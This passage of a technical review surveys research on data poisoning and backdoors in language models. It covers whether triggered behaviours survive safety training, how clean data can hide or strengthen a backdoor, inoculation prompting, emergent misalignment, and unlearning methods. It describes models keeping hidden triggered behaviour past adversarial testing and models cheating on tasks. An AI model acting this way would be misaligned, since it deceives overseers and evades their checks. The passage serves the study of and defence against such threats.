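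The negative documents had a less durable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pre-training chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But negative documents that appeared only late in the base model's training left an increase in misaligned actions that lasted through post-training.

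These associations were not rare, since millions of artificial documents described the same kind of conduct in many settings. Their effect is therefore weak evidence of what a few hundred documents could do. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with users seeking dangerous or abusive material rather than with an AI system deceiving its developers. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so their error bars reflect variation between question wordings, not between training runs.

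### Explaining the conflict

The table compares the experiments. "Addressed" means that the later training included requests similar to the triggered ones, or taught the opposite of the triggered behaviour.

| Study | When the model learned the association | Parameters | Did the safety data address the behaviour? | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Claude models of several sizes | In adversarial training, but without the trigger | Supervised, reinforcement, adversarial | Could survive all three |
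| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish, prompt repetition and biased comparisons | Pre-training | 0.6–7B | No | Supervised, DPO | Measurable effect remained |
| Zhang and colleagues, harmful requests | Pre-training | 0.6–7B | Yes | Supervised, DPO | Did not persist |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Resumed pre-training | 6.9B | Yes | Supervised | Close to 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | Undisclosed | Yes | Supervised | Below 30% |
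| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1.7–8B | Yes | DPO or reinforcement | Close to 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | 0.6–4B | No | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement | 0.1% to 50.9% of attempts |
| Tice and colleagues, positive documents | Pre-training | 6.9B | Only loosely | Supervised, DPO | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% |

The stage at which a model learned an association does not explain whether the association survived safety training. Some associations from pre-training survived and others did not, and the same is true of associations from fine-tuning. The stage could still have some influence, because nobody has planted the same backdoor at each stage and then applied the same safety training.

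Model size is one of the few factors that researchers have varied on its own. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, average success rose with size for both triggers, but the three runs at each size varied widely and the ranges often overlapped. Larger models may also have learned the association better initially, which would produce the same final result as losing less of it. Size cannot explain the disagreement between studies, because clean preference training disabled the backdoor in 8B models while a 4B agent kept a stronger one.

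The training method doesn't explain the difference either. Sanderson and colleagues applied DPO and reinforcement learning separately to models with the same kind of backdoor, and each removed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' agents went through versions of both methods and kept their backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* found supervised fine-tuning the most effective method, but Hu and colleagues' agents also had a long period of it. The amount of training is an equally poor explanation, since Pythia lost its backdoor in 250 updates and the agents kept theirs through about 11,000.

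In most of the results, safety training removed a behaviour if the safety data addressed it and left it in place otherwise. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues offer the closest comparison, because they tested four behaviours with the same model sizes, proportion of poisoned data and post-training. Only compliance with harmful requests disappeared, and the safety data opposed that behaviour directly. The harmful requests in the poisoned documents even came from the same dataset that later supplied the safe answers. Nothing in the safety data taught the models to stop writing gibberish after a strange string. But the compliance backdoor may also have been weaker from the start, because giving a useful answer to a harmful request takes skill and writing gibberish does not.

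*Sleeper Agents* is the main exception. Adversarial training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced, but the model could learn to stop that behaviour on the testers' prompts and keep it for the trigger. The German questions that Souly and colleagues used did not contain their trigger either, yet the trigger stopped working. Their models may have generalised more broadly from this training because they were smaller, or because their backdoors were shallower than ones planted with a large amount of malicious data and hidden reasoning. The published comparisons cannot separate these possibilities.

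The number of poisoned examples has some effect of its own. Using the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of the 4B agent's data from 0.1% to 0.0005% (about 2,500 documents). The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. However, they ran each setting only once, and poisoning 0.01% of the data gave a success rate of just 0.8%, so the shape of the relationship is uncertain. A large amount of poisoned data also did not guarantee survival. The harmful-request backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did not last, although it had as much poisoned data as the behaviours that did.

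The studies disagree partly because they measure persistence differently. Hu and colleagues count a backdoor with a success rate of 1.8% per attempt as persistent because it succeeded at least once on 10.5% of prompts. The same 1.8% would look close to zero in the charts of Souly and colleagues or Sanderson and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if the model differs measurably from a clean one. These differences cannot explain the largest gaps, such as 50.9% against nearly zero, but they mean that studies can reach opposite conclusions about backdoors of similar strength.

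A more decisive experiment would give copies of one backdoored model the same amount of safety training, varying only how closely the training prompts resemble prompts containing the trigger. Repeating it at several model sizes would show whether larger models are more likely to learn the safe behavior only for the prompts used in that training.

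## Can clean data hide or strengthen an association?

A small share of bad data can do harm even in a large training set, although developers often expect good examples to dilute it. The number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor hardly depends on how much clean data surrounds them. Experiments published in 2026 also found that clean data sometimes confined a bad behaviour to a narrow range of prompts, where ordinary tests missed it, and sometimes helped to create a backdoor that the bad examples could not create by themselves.

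### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then produced praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice in response to prompts unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behavior is called emergent misalignment, and He and colleagues relied on it to build their second model organism.

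*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to prevent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad examples: mixing in good examples, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions from the original work on this problem, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had other models judge them. With all three methods, few or none of the answers were misaligned. But misaligned answers reappeared when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble the training data. They call this conditional misalignment, and it works like a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger.

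Some of this dependence on context exists before anyone tries to fix the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that when GPT-4o is fine-tuned only on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers rises from 20% to 65% if the prompt evokes coding. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the model's general tendencies and also teaches it context-specific ones, and that the three methods mainly reduce the general ones.

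### Good examples mixed with bad ones

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous. The fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, while all the other dishes were safe.

With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The result was less clear for GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to general questions, even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

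In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string in a template. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
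|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Making one training example in ten an ordinary conversation hid nearly all the misbehaviour from the standard test. Raising the share of conversations from 10% to 80% reduced GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate mixture and fell as the share of insecure code rose further. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that this was not due to chance.

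### Good examples after bad ones

Much less misalignment survived when the clean data came after the insecure code than when the two were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and 0.41% were misaligned under the coding prompt. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions answered 100 times in each of three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some misalignment remained, but far less than the 22.3% that survived in a mixture.

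One likely reason is that a mixture includes insecure code until the end of training, while later training on conversations can weaken the habit because it adds no new examples of insecure code. However, the two experiments did not use the same amounts of good and bad data, so they do not isolate the effect of order.

Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The safety examples resembled the chat-like tests but not the agent tests, which fits the pattern in other studies of safety training.

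### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data and places an instruction before them that requests the bad behaviour. Developers then omit the instruction when people use the model. They hope training will tie the behaviour to the instruction without changing how the model behaves otherwise. If this works as intended, the instruction should become a trigger for the behaviour.

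Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with inoculation, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the nine models in which inoculation had worked called themselves Hitler almost every time.

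Other prompts also triggered the behaviour. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the nine models but made others claim to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered it at substantial rates. A second, differently worded inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the trigger's breadth evidently depends on details that are hard to predict.

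Training on insecure code gave a similar result. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 on such code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", they could bring out misaligned answers by telling the model to be truth-seeking or honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often on answers written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the basic version and 3.1% when the training data included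 reasoning. Reasoning accounts for only part of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the training data contained the same answers with the reasoning removed.

These differences may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Their tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they would have missed behaviour that depended on it.

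### When clean data creates a backdoor

A model trained only on insecure code is already misaligned, and adding clean data only limits where the misalignment appears. In the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the bad examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones.

The first experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output has no visible connection to it. Subliminal learning works when both models start from the same parameters. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words. The clean lists came from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none.

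After training on 5,000 of Michael's lists, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Three other experiments had the same structure:

| Experiment | Training data without clean examples | Training data with clean examples | Behaviour with trigger, before clean examples | Behaviour with trigger, after | Behaviour without trigger, after |
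|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists | 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names | 600 poisoned | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misalignment from cheating | 970 poisoned | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 poisoned, plus other digits | The same, plus 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

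In the bird experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael with bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, and the clean ones answered James or Alice with names from the same book that are still in use. The model then answered Michael's questions about other subjects in a 19th-century manner. The 71.9% figure is probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge model had counted from a similar set of runs, only 55.5% had a coherent period persona. If the same proportion applied here, the true rate would be about 40%, still far above 8.1%.

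The cheating experiment combined this effect with inoculation. Each poisoned example followed an inoculation prompt and met a stated scoring rule while ignoring the point of the task. One, for example, defined "genetic algorithm" with a bare list of keywords because the user was scoring keyword density. The training set always had 970 examples, so clean data replaced bad data. The model trained on a fifth as many bad examples gave more than twice as many misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. This is the smallest of the four effects, and Clarke and colleagues reported the highest rate each run reached at any stage of training. Reporting the highest rate raised the figure for a model trained only on clean examples from 4.3% to 5.4%, so it can't explain a rate of 15.7%.

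Longer training does not explain the results. Qwen3-8B still gave no German answers when trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many updates as the largest mixture required. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4.0% German answers. In the digit experiment, every run had the same number of updates.

The digit experiment also suggests that clean data helped the classifier link the wrong label to the patch. The researchers added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. After training on these, the classifier also called 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 a 7, because it had associated the label with the digits instead of the patch. Adding correctly labelled, unpatched images of the same digits broke that association. The patch then also worked on 5, 6, 8 and 9, even though no training image of those digits had combined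 the patch with a wrong label. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not strengthen the backdoor.

### The conditions

Clean data can have this effect only if the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, German answers disappeared in all nine, including some versions where more than 90% of answers had been German with the names.

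The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data in other respects. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers was 0%. When they replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the instruction answers came from. This resemblance mattered less in the cheating experiment, where general instructions gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matched clean data and 6.0% for mathematics problems.

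Clean data added little when the bad examples were strong enough on their own. Training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger made Qwen3-8B misaligned in 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%, as expected from dilution. But when the researchers put an inoculation prompt before the bad examples only, the model trained on the same mixture gave misaligned answers 49.4% to 54.2% of the time with that prompt and 3.3% to 5.4% of the time without it, so the models trained with and without the inoculation prompt would look alike on ordinary prompts.

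The training method also matters. When the researchers replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, with a simpler one that does not adjust the step size for each parameter, no German answers appeared. The new association was also not always stable. When they trained all the parameters of a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, instead of a low-rank adapter, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six later lost the association completely while still training on the same data. None of nine adapter runs lost it, although these used a higher learning rate.

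In all the language experiments, Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in one training set. They did not test whether clean data in a later stage can strengthen a weak association. In most experiments that added clean data later, it weakened associations. Their language models were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the trigger was usually the same name.

The poisoned lists changed the model's activations even when it never answered in German. The researchers measured how far training had shifted the activations in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. The instruction itself caused a shift of about 736. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted by 100 for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, which suggests a weak general tendency towards German, too small to change its answers. A model trained on 5,000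 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones shifted by 600 for Michael and almost not at all for other names, so its tendency was strong and tied to the name.

### A regression model

To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to a target while penalising large weights. Let u be the strength of the task feature (a request for numbers, say), v the strength of the trigger feature, and y the amount of the trait in the answer. The method chooses the weights w_task and w_trigger that minimise

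Σ (y − w_task·u − w_trigger·v)² + λ(w_task² + w_trigger²)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In fine-tuning, the penalty stands for whatever keeps the model close to its starting point. The researchers assume that the task feature is much stronger than the trigger feature, since a whole request takes up more of the prompt than a name does.

Take 100 poisoned examples with u = 3, v = 1 and y = 1, and let λ = 10. The best weights solve

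910·w_task + 300·w_trigger = 300

300·w_task + 110·w_trigger = 100

which gives w_task ≈ 0.30 and w_trigger ≈ 0.10. The prediction for a poisoned example is 3 × 0.30 + 0.10, or about 1, so the fit is nearly perfect. Most of the credit goes to the task because its larger feature can produce the same prediction with a smaller weight, and so a smaller penalty. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is only 0.10.

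If we now add 1,000 clean examples with u = 3, v = 0 and y = 0, a task weight of 0.30 would predict 0.9 for each of them instead of 0. The new examples change 910 to 9,910 in the first equation and leave everything else the same. The solution is now w_task ≈ 0.003 and w_trigger ≈ 0.90. The poisoned examples haven't changed, but the trigger's weight is nine times as large because the task weight is now too small to fit them.

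The general formula of Clarke and colleagues gives the same numbers. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature. The value q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. Here a = 10/9 and c = 10. Without clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.1 + 9) = 0.099. With 1,000 clean examples and q = 1, L = 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 0.901. If q is 0, L stays at 0.099 however much clean data there is, much as general instructions failed to produce any German answers.

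The formula also predicts that, in a training set of fixed size, the effect will peak when at most half the data is poisoned. In the German experiment with 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 30% poisoned data in one set of runs and 35% in another.

Some results do not fit the formula. With the numbers above, poisoned examples alone could never raise L above 0.1, but Gemma-3-4b-it began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and with 200,000 it always did. In another experiment, where a deliberately misaligned model wrote the number lists, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists but only 26% with 150,000 of each, although the formula predicts an increase. The researchers offer their mathematical model as a simplified hypothesis, and it is more convincing as an explanation of why clean data can help than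 as a way to calculate how much.

### The number of poisoned examples still matters

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, while these experiments found that it could make all the difference. The formula shows how both can be true. As n_c grows, the last term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and L approaches

1 / (1 + c/n_p)

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With c = 10, this ceiling is 0.91 for 100 poisoned examples and 0.50 for 10. The first clean examples can therefore have a large effect, and once there are plenty of them, adding more changes almost nothing. Souly and colleagues always had plenty, since their 250 poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the training data.

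The number lists show the same levelling off. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German answers in each run was between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data in that test, up to 400,000 lists. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers, while 500 produced them 18.0% of the time and 1,500 produced them 70.0% of the time.

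However, with only 500 poisoned lists, too much clean data weakened the effect again, roughly when the average batch contained less than one poisoned list. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used must have been spread much more thinly than that, but their backdoors still worked. A model may be able to learn from one page of gibberish at a time because the signal is so strong, but it may need several lists of numbers in the same batch to learn their fainter pattern.

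A suspicious set of examples can therefore look harmless when a model trains on it alone. The 970 cheating examples would have passed such a test, because the model trained only on them gave 6.7% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. A better test would mix the suspicious examples with clean data of the same kind and try prompts that share the suspicious examples' distinctive features.

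### Narrowing the trigger

Including clean examples for contrast can also make inoculation safer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which most answers combine useful and harmful traits, such as correct financial terminology and reckless investment advice. Discarding every harmful answer would waste most of the useful material, so the researchers wanted models to learn the useful trait without the harmful one.

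Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, starts with a small set of examples that contain only the wanted trait. In the main experiments, these examples were 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. They placed varied prompts before these clean examples, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and instructions *not* to show the unwanted trait. They placed the inoculation prompt before all the other examples.

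This method was compared with ordinary inoculation in six pairings of a wanted and an unwanted trait, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, models trained with this method showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. In the three pairings with harmful advice, they also showed less emergent misalignment. Repeating the clean examples does not fully explain the improvement, since ordinary inoculation with the same repetitions did worse. Clean answers left among the inoculated examples did little damage, but harmful answers that slipped into the clean set made the unwanted trait considerably more common.

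The model still shows the unwanted trait when someone requests it with the inoculation prompt. To weaken this response, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the harmful answers under that prompt with clean ones. The trait declined roughly in proportion to the number of harmful answers. Clean data dilutes bad data here, as people expect, because the clean examples contain the trigger. The regression model predicts the same effect. Changing y from 1 to 0 in half of the 100 poisoned examples, without changing their features, halves the trigger's weight from 0.90 to 0.45.

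In another version, the unwanted trait was strong only when the prompt also contained a particular password, which a developer could strip from users' requests. Wrong or slightly altered passwords brought out much less of it. But the researchers used a fixed set of test prompts and did not search systematically for others that might bring out the trait. Such prompts can be hard to guess, as "Never adopt any unexpected characters" was for the Hitler models.

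## Can machine unlearning delete an association when the examples are known?

If developers know exactly which training examples taught a model an unwanted association, they could retrain the model from scratch without those examples, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model. Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result by changing the finished model. The examples to be unlearned are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Many methods can disable a simple backdoor in an image classifier when given the complete forget set, but they are less reliable against other kinds of poisoning. Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether a model stops giving an answer, which is a weaker requirement than removing the examples' influence.

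### The standard of a retrained model

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples vary at random. The definition of unlearning therefore compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. If D is the training data and F the forget set, unlearning is exact when

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

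Researchers usually accept an approximation. One common version, which comes from the mathematics of privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and 20% of retraining runs would produce a model that makes a certain mistake. Then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearning runs must produce such a model too. An unlearning method that never produced one would fail the test.

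Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, with a model retrained without that data as the reference. Much of what researchers call unlearning in language models, they argue, has a different aim. Some methods lower the probability of particular answers, scramble the model's activations on a subject, or overwrite one fact with another. Others train the model to refuse, or filter what it writes.

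One example is a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to undo this. If the model refused to answer the original questions, it would pass a test of whether it repeats the solutions, even if it kept all the mathematical skill it had gained from them. A model retrained without the solutions would lack the skill that came from them. Backdoors raise the same problem, because a model trained on poisoned examples can learn a response that extends to prompts outside the forget set.

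Few standard tests compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the examples to be forgotten. TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, includes this comparison, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies used TOFU without it. WMDP measures whether a model gets worse at answering questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and does not specify which training examples should be forgotten. On tests like these, a lower score counts as better, even though a retrained model might still answer some questions correctly because it learned the answers from other sources.

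Nobody can retrain a frontier model for every deletion request, so Yoon and colleagues say researchers can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the forget set entered training, and state what it approximates. They also accept that many developers only need a model not to output certain content, but they would give that goal another name. The distinction matters in practice because unlearned models tend to regain the lost content when developers fine-tune them on harmless data, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found.

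### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It takes the usual training loss, −log P(a|q) for an answer a to a question q, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. This amounts to minimising

L_GA = average of log P(a|q) over the forget set

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set and the model. Its main weakness is that it lowers log P, the log-probability of the answer, which has no lower limit, so training never converges. As in ordinary training, the gradient on the logit of a single-token answer with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. Ascent is therefore weakest when the model gives the answer a high probability and strongest when that probability is already close to zero.

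The unlearning updates also change parameters that other abilities use. Their effect on the retain set depends on the inner product of the forget set's and retain set's gradients, just as the effect of clean training on a backdoor depends on the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients. When the forget and retain sets train similar behavior, their gradients point in similar directions, and forgetting one damages the other. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) uses this overlap to explain why selective unlearning is hard.

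Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage:

L_GD = L_GA + λ · (average of −log P(a|q) over the retain set)

The constant λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. If λ is too low, the method behaves like plain gradient ascent. If λ is too high, or the forget and retain sets are too closely related, the model may forget very little. The method also needs suitable retain data.

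Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and tracks the ratio r between the answer's current probability and its original probability. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

with β usually set to 1. Differentiating this gives the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1 and the two methods make the same update. As the answer becomes less likely, w shrinks towards zero. For a single-token answer that starts at a probability of 95%, the pushes on its score compare as follows:

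| Current probability of the answer | Gradient ascent | NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

NPO's updates therefore shrink at the point where gradient ascent's are largest, which limits the damage but can also leave some of the association in place. An answer with a 1% probability may still be far more likely than it would be in a model never trained on it.

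Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activations h on forget-set text move towards a fixed point c·u, while its activations on retain-set text stay close to those of the original model, h_ref:

L_RMU = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + λ · (average of ‖h − h_ref‖² over the retain set)

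With RMU, later layers receive meaningless input when the subject comes up. A retrained model, the standard for unlearning, would process the same text normally but lack the information, so RMU is not designed to meet that standard. Yoon and colleagues classify it as obfuscation.

Selective synaptic dampening involves no further training. It estimates how important each parameter θ_i is to the forget set (I_F,i) and to the whole training set (I_i), using roughly the average squared gradient. Parameters that matter disproportionately to the forget set then shrink:

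θ_i becomes θ_i · min(λ·I_i / I_F,i, 1) if I_F,i > α·I_i, and stays the same otherwise

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter fifty times as important to the forget set as to the data overall would keep 2% of its value, and one five times as important would keep all of it. The method assumes that networks memorise odd examples in parameters they hardly use for anything else. It fails when the importance estimates are poor. If the estimate of a parameter's importance to the data overall is wrongly close to zero, the ratio of the two importances becomes huge and the method shrinks that parameter even if the model needs it.

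In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the four training-based methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 11,600 facts, then tried to remove either the 1,160 whose subjects had the fewest monthly Wikipedia page views or the 1,160 whose subjects had the most. The table shows the share of words in the correct answers that the model still produced, from 0 to 1.

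| Method | Rare facts to forget | Other facts | Popular facts to forget | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

No method removed the target facts while preserving the rest. RMU damaged the other facts more than its targets, and gradient difference left the popular facts intact. Results also depended heavily on the settings. With a forget set of 15% of the facts, gradient ascent left rare facts almost untouched at one learning rate (0.941). Doubling that rate erased them (0.021), along with nearly everything else in the dataset (0.038). A model damaged this way might answer a question about the atomic number of hassium with "coffee coffee!!!!". General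 ability declined much less. In the 10% runs on popular facts, gradient ascent reduced the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 0.670 to 0.659.

### Poisoned examples when all of them are known

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods could remove behaviour that a model had learned from poisoned examples. They gave each method a forget set containing only the poisoned examples. According to Yoon and colleagues, existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several types of attack and model architectures.

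One of the attacks was Witches' Brew, which makes tiny changes to training images, without changing their correct labels, so that the model misclassifies a particular test image. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues found no existing method effective against it except retraining without the poisoned images. Knowing which images were poisoned was therefore enough to undo the attack by retraining, but not by methods that avoid full retraining. One likely reason is that the poisoned images have correct labels. Gradient ascent on them makes the model less likely to predict those labels, which has little to do with its mistake on the test image. In an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned examples pair the trigger with the wrong label, so gradient ascent works directly against that association.

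Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, show that how well unlearning works depends greatly on the kind of poisoning. They tested many unlearning methods on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For one attack, they put a small patch on 5,000 training images and labelled them all as class 0. Most methods removed this backdoor, bringing the attack success rate close to that of a retrained model while preserving accuracy on clean images. The retrained model's rate was about 10% because a tenth of the test images belonged to class 0, so a rate of zero would have been a sign of damage.

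The other attack swapped the labels between pairs of classes, and different methods succeeded against it. FCS and NIU were among the most effective methods at undoing 2,500 swapped labels, but both were among the five that failed on the backdoor, which still worked 35% of the time after FCS. The ranking also changed with the number of swapped labels. With 2,500, ℓ1-sparsity, which pushes many parameters towards zero, restored accuracy on the affected classes but left the wrong labels largely in place. With 5,000, it gave the best balance of all the methods.

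A developer could not have used results on one attack to pick the right method for the other. The poisoned images also made up 5% to 10% of the training data, so these experiments provide little evidence about associations that a model learns from a handful of examples.

### When only some of the poisoned examples are known

In practice, a developer who discovers that a dataset is poisoned will probably find only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining without those examples then also fails. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned images and the developer found 50, the retrained model would learn the backdoor again from the other 450. We would expect this because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data.

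A model retrained without the 50 images in the forget set is still the correct reference for unlearning those images. But the developer wants a model trained without any of the 500 poisoned images, which nobody can build without finding them all. Methods that train on the retain set have the same problem, because that set still contains poisoned images. In an earlier benchmark by Goel and colleagues, two leading methods of this kind had only limited success even when at least 80% of the poisoned images were known.

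Dampening avoids the problem because it does not train on anything. It uses the contaminated retain set to estimate which parameters matter in general, but this estimate is an average, which a few hundred poisoned images among 50,000 hardly affect. In the same benchmark, dampening removed much of the backdoor, but accuracy fell considerably. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) made two changes in *Potion* to reduce this loss of accuracy.

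Potion first changes how dampening estimates each parameter's importance. An earlier variant measured how strongly each parameter affects the squared size of the model's output, while Potion uses the size without squaring it. Squaring exaggerates differences, and the more extreme ratios it produces can lead the method to shrink the wrong parameters.

Potion dampens a little more at each attempt until the model gives the known poisoned images their false labels only 20% as often as before. It does not aim for zero because a few of these images may actually belong to the attacker's chosen class, and only a damaged model would get those wrong. This works better than stopping when accuracy on the retain set drops, as developers normally do, because the retain set still contains undiscovered poison. A successful repair makes the model disagree with the wrong labels on that poison, which looks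 like damage.

The researchers averaged their results over two image datasets, three amounts of poison (100, 500 or 1,000 images) and different shares of the poisoned images being known, from 10% to 100%. "Healed" is how often the model gives test images with the trigger their true label, as a percentage of the rate for a model retrained without any poison.

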